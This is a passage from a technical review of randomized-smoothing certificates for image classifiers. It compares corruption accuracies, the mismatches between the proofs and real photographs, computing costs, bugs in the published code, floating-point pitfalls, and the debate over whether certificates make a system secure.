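| Gaussian blur | 11.2% | 15.2% | 33.0% |
| Defocus blur | 14.0% | 22.6% | 25.6% |
| Motion blur | 14.2% | 25.2% | 11.4% |
| Snow | 16.0% | 22.6% | 13.8% |
| Fog | 24.0% | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| Contrast | 4.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Brightness | 56.8% | 56.6% | 35.8% |

Pixelation and Gaussian blur account for 84% of the smoothed classifier's total gain over the undefended model. Across the other 17 corruptions, the average gain is less than one point, and the undefended model does better on eight of them. The smoothed classifier was trained on blurred pictures, which may be why it does well when fine detail is missing. Its training also included slight pixel noise, which the certificate does not cover, so some of the gain comes from training rather than the vote.

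The result for brightness is surprising, because brightness is one of the changes the classifier trained on. The undefended model labels 56.8% of the images correctly, so most are still recognizable. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that even people struggle with such severely altered images.

Resistance to corruptions does not lead to certificates either. When Li and colleagues smoothed the AugMix network in the same way, its certified accuracy against the four-way combination was zero on ImageNet and 0.4% on CIFAR-10.

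### From the formula to the photograph

A change inside the certified family can look different in a real photograph. For shifts, the proof assumes that a mirror image of the picture fills the gap at the edge. After a sideways shift of 100 pixels, mirrored content fills 45% of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Turning a camera brings new scenery into view instead, so the certificate covers shifting the image file this way but not turning the camera.

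The mask used for rotation avoids this problem. It blackens the corners, about 21% of a square picture, so nothing an attacker puts there can affect the result. If a camera rolls about its line of sight, the remaining circle shows the same part of the scene. However, the camera samples the scene afresh, whereas the formula averages pixels from the earlier photograph. The two images therefore differ in fine detail, and the proof must allow for the difference.

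The 0.05 allowance in Li and colleagues' results is too small to cover even rounding. Saving a masked 224 × 224 photograph with 8 bits per colour channel typically changes it by about 0.39, nearly eight times the allowance. Fischer and colleagues include 8-bit rounding in their error bounds, but their ImageNet bounds hold only against random attacks.

Brightness certificates ignore clipping. To include it, Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as two more parameters and applying their general condition. That would take more work than they imply, because their theorem requires a one-to-one relationship between parameters before and after the attack, and clipping violates it. Once an attacker has clipped a picture, a milder random clip has no further effect, so many random parameters give the same image.

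Real lighting also differs from the formula, which adds a constant to each pixel. A stronger lamp multiplies the light from each surface, and moving the lamp shifts the shadows. None of the certificates for 2D images covers these changes or a new viewpoint.

### Computing time and errors in the code

On one graphics card, certifying an ImageNet photograph took Li and colleagues about 45 seconds for brightness or blur, 326 seconds for contrast with brightness, and 39 minutes for rotation. Adding brightness and a small pixel change raised the rotation average to 58 minutes. At 39 minutes each, their 500 test photographs need almost 14 days for rotation alone. A deployed classifier that relies on rates measured in advance needs only a vote for each photograph.

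The computation smoothing requires matters more for larger models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that process both images and text, and describes needing tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples as a challenge.

A proof also protects a system only if the code implements it correctly, and both of the early programs for smoothing over transformations contained bugs. Fischer and colleagues published a corrected edition of their results because of one. Li and colleagues thank Adel Bibi, a *DeformRS* researcher, for pointing out another in their initial implementation. Neither group's note describes the bug or its effect on the results.

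Attacks can reveal a faulty certificate, because certified accuracy should never exceed accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues cite this pattern in their results as verification. But the check is weak when the gap between the two accuracies is wide. For shifts on ImageNet the gap is 19 points, so code that overstated certified accuracy by ten points would still pass.

Correct code can still issue false certificates, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, construct a classifier that receives a certified radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at distance 0.8. The theorem assumes that noise can take any real value. On a computer, the possible sums of a pixel value and noise depend on the original value, and a specially designed classifier can exploit this. Voráček and Hein also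 use this weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

For images with a fixed set of pixel values, the corrected procedure runs nearly as fast as the uncorrected one, and it assumes only a source of fair coin flips. In tests on ordinary image classifiers, its certificates were very similar to the uncorrected ones. So although rounding leaves a gap in the proof, it probably isn't a large source of error in the published accuracies.

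### Does a certificate make a system secure?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. This is mainly because a certificate shows how stable a label is, not whether it is correct, so an attacked image can be certified with the wrong label. In their example, a classifier gives every input the same label with 75% confidence, so every input gets a certificate, although most of the labels are wrong.

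They also argue that certificates can help an attacker by showing which areas to skip when searching for adversarial examples, and recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They warn of "security theater", in which the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, even though a certificate for small pixel changes is unlikely to cover a rotation or a shift.

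They accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. They also consider the reply that these methods are still meant for specialists, who know the limits, and respond that other people will eventually read the same claims without that knowledge.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) that the standard way to use a certificate is to certify the image received, trust the label if the certificate covers the attacker's whole range, and otherwise abstain. If the attacker stayed within that range, a trusted label is the one the system would have given the original image, apart from rare sampling failures, so the attacker can make the system abstain but cannot turn a correct answer into a trusted wrong one.

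This answer requires an individual guarantee, which smoothing gives for pixel noise and unclipped brightness changes. For rotations on ImageNet, Li and colleagues' results give only a distributional guarantee and IndivSPT fails, so Cullen and colleagues' objection is strongest there.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for pixel distances by arguing that proofs end the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence.

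The 2023 paper also argues that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not conflict in principle. The 28 points lost to rotation on ImageNet do not refute this, because Li and colleagues did little to optimize their training. But nobody has yet shown that better training removes most of that loss.

The two positions are compatible. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified range, but they dispute how much protection this gives when nobody knows what an attacker will do.

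### Have newer methods raised the figures?

At an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy for pixel noise has risen from 49% in 2019 to 74% with the denoising method of Hedayatnia and colleagues. Earlier diffusion denoising methods reach 62% without further training the classifier and 68% after training it on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues combine a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million.

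They tested no rotations or other transformations. Their method could help with rotation, because a rotation certificate consists of many pixel-noise certificates for rotated copies. At σ = 0.5, their classifier has a benign accuracy of 79%, compared with 46% for the rotation classifier of Li and colleagues. But every rotated copy has to be certified, and the denoiser would have to handle pictures with a black surround. It would also have to run on every noisy sample, and the procedure already takes 39 minutes per photograph. The benefit for brightness or blur is less clear, because those votes use brightened or blurred copies that contain no pixel noise to remove.

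The figures for transformations have improved much less. For contrast with brightness on ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues improved on Li and colleagues by less than one point. For rotations of up to 30°, no later smoothing method appears to have beaten 30.4% with a proof that covers every angle in that range. Deterministic proofs have become much faster, but they still certified almost none of the runway images against camera rotation.

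Niazi and colleagues report that their certificates along the directions in which similar faces vary persist when the facial attributes in the test photographs differ from those in training. This is encouraging for use on new data, but the certificates don't give a range of angles or brightness levels. Brignac and colleagues found that voting over synthesized radar views works better than pixel noise even with the same number of classifier queries, but it takes more computation and provides no certificate.

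Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed by weakening the guarantee. They replace the certificate with a proxy, a test that needs little computation and might approve an image when the network's top score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold with a calibration set of unlabelled images, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and wrongly relabelled by an attack. This average guarantee does not certify any individual input.

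On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 network queries each. The proxy approved 56% with 51 queries each, 50 of them to choose the label. If attackers alter every input, the 5% limit allows up to 9% of the approved answers to be wrong, though the measured error was 2.3% of inputs. A second version, which runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, approved 72% but needed 829 queries on average.

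The radius of 0.14 is smaller than the change caused by rounding a photograph to 8 bits, and a brightness shift of one grey level is ten times as large as the radius. These results therefore cover none of the visible changes discussed here.

The proof could extend to additive transformations, because it needs only a bound on how much an attack can change a probability. In the simplest version, the false-approval rate on noisy calibration images must stay below

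Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where α is the permitted rate under attack and r the size of the change. For the pixel-noise experiment, a limit of 5% under attack requires a rate below 2.7% in calibration. For brightness shifts of 0.4 with σ = 0.4, the rate must stay below 0.41%.

The method counts one extra error as a precaution, so the brightness case needs about 245 calibration images even if the proxy makes no mistakes. For shifts of 100 pixels with σ = 30, the same rule would require more than three million. Such proxies could greatly reduce the computation needed for brightness certificates, but they are poorly suited to large shifts.
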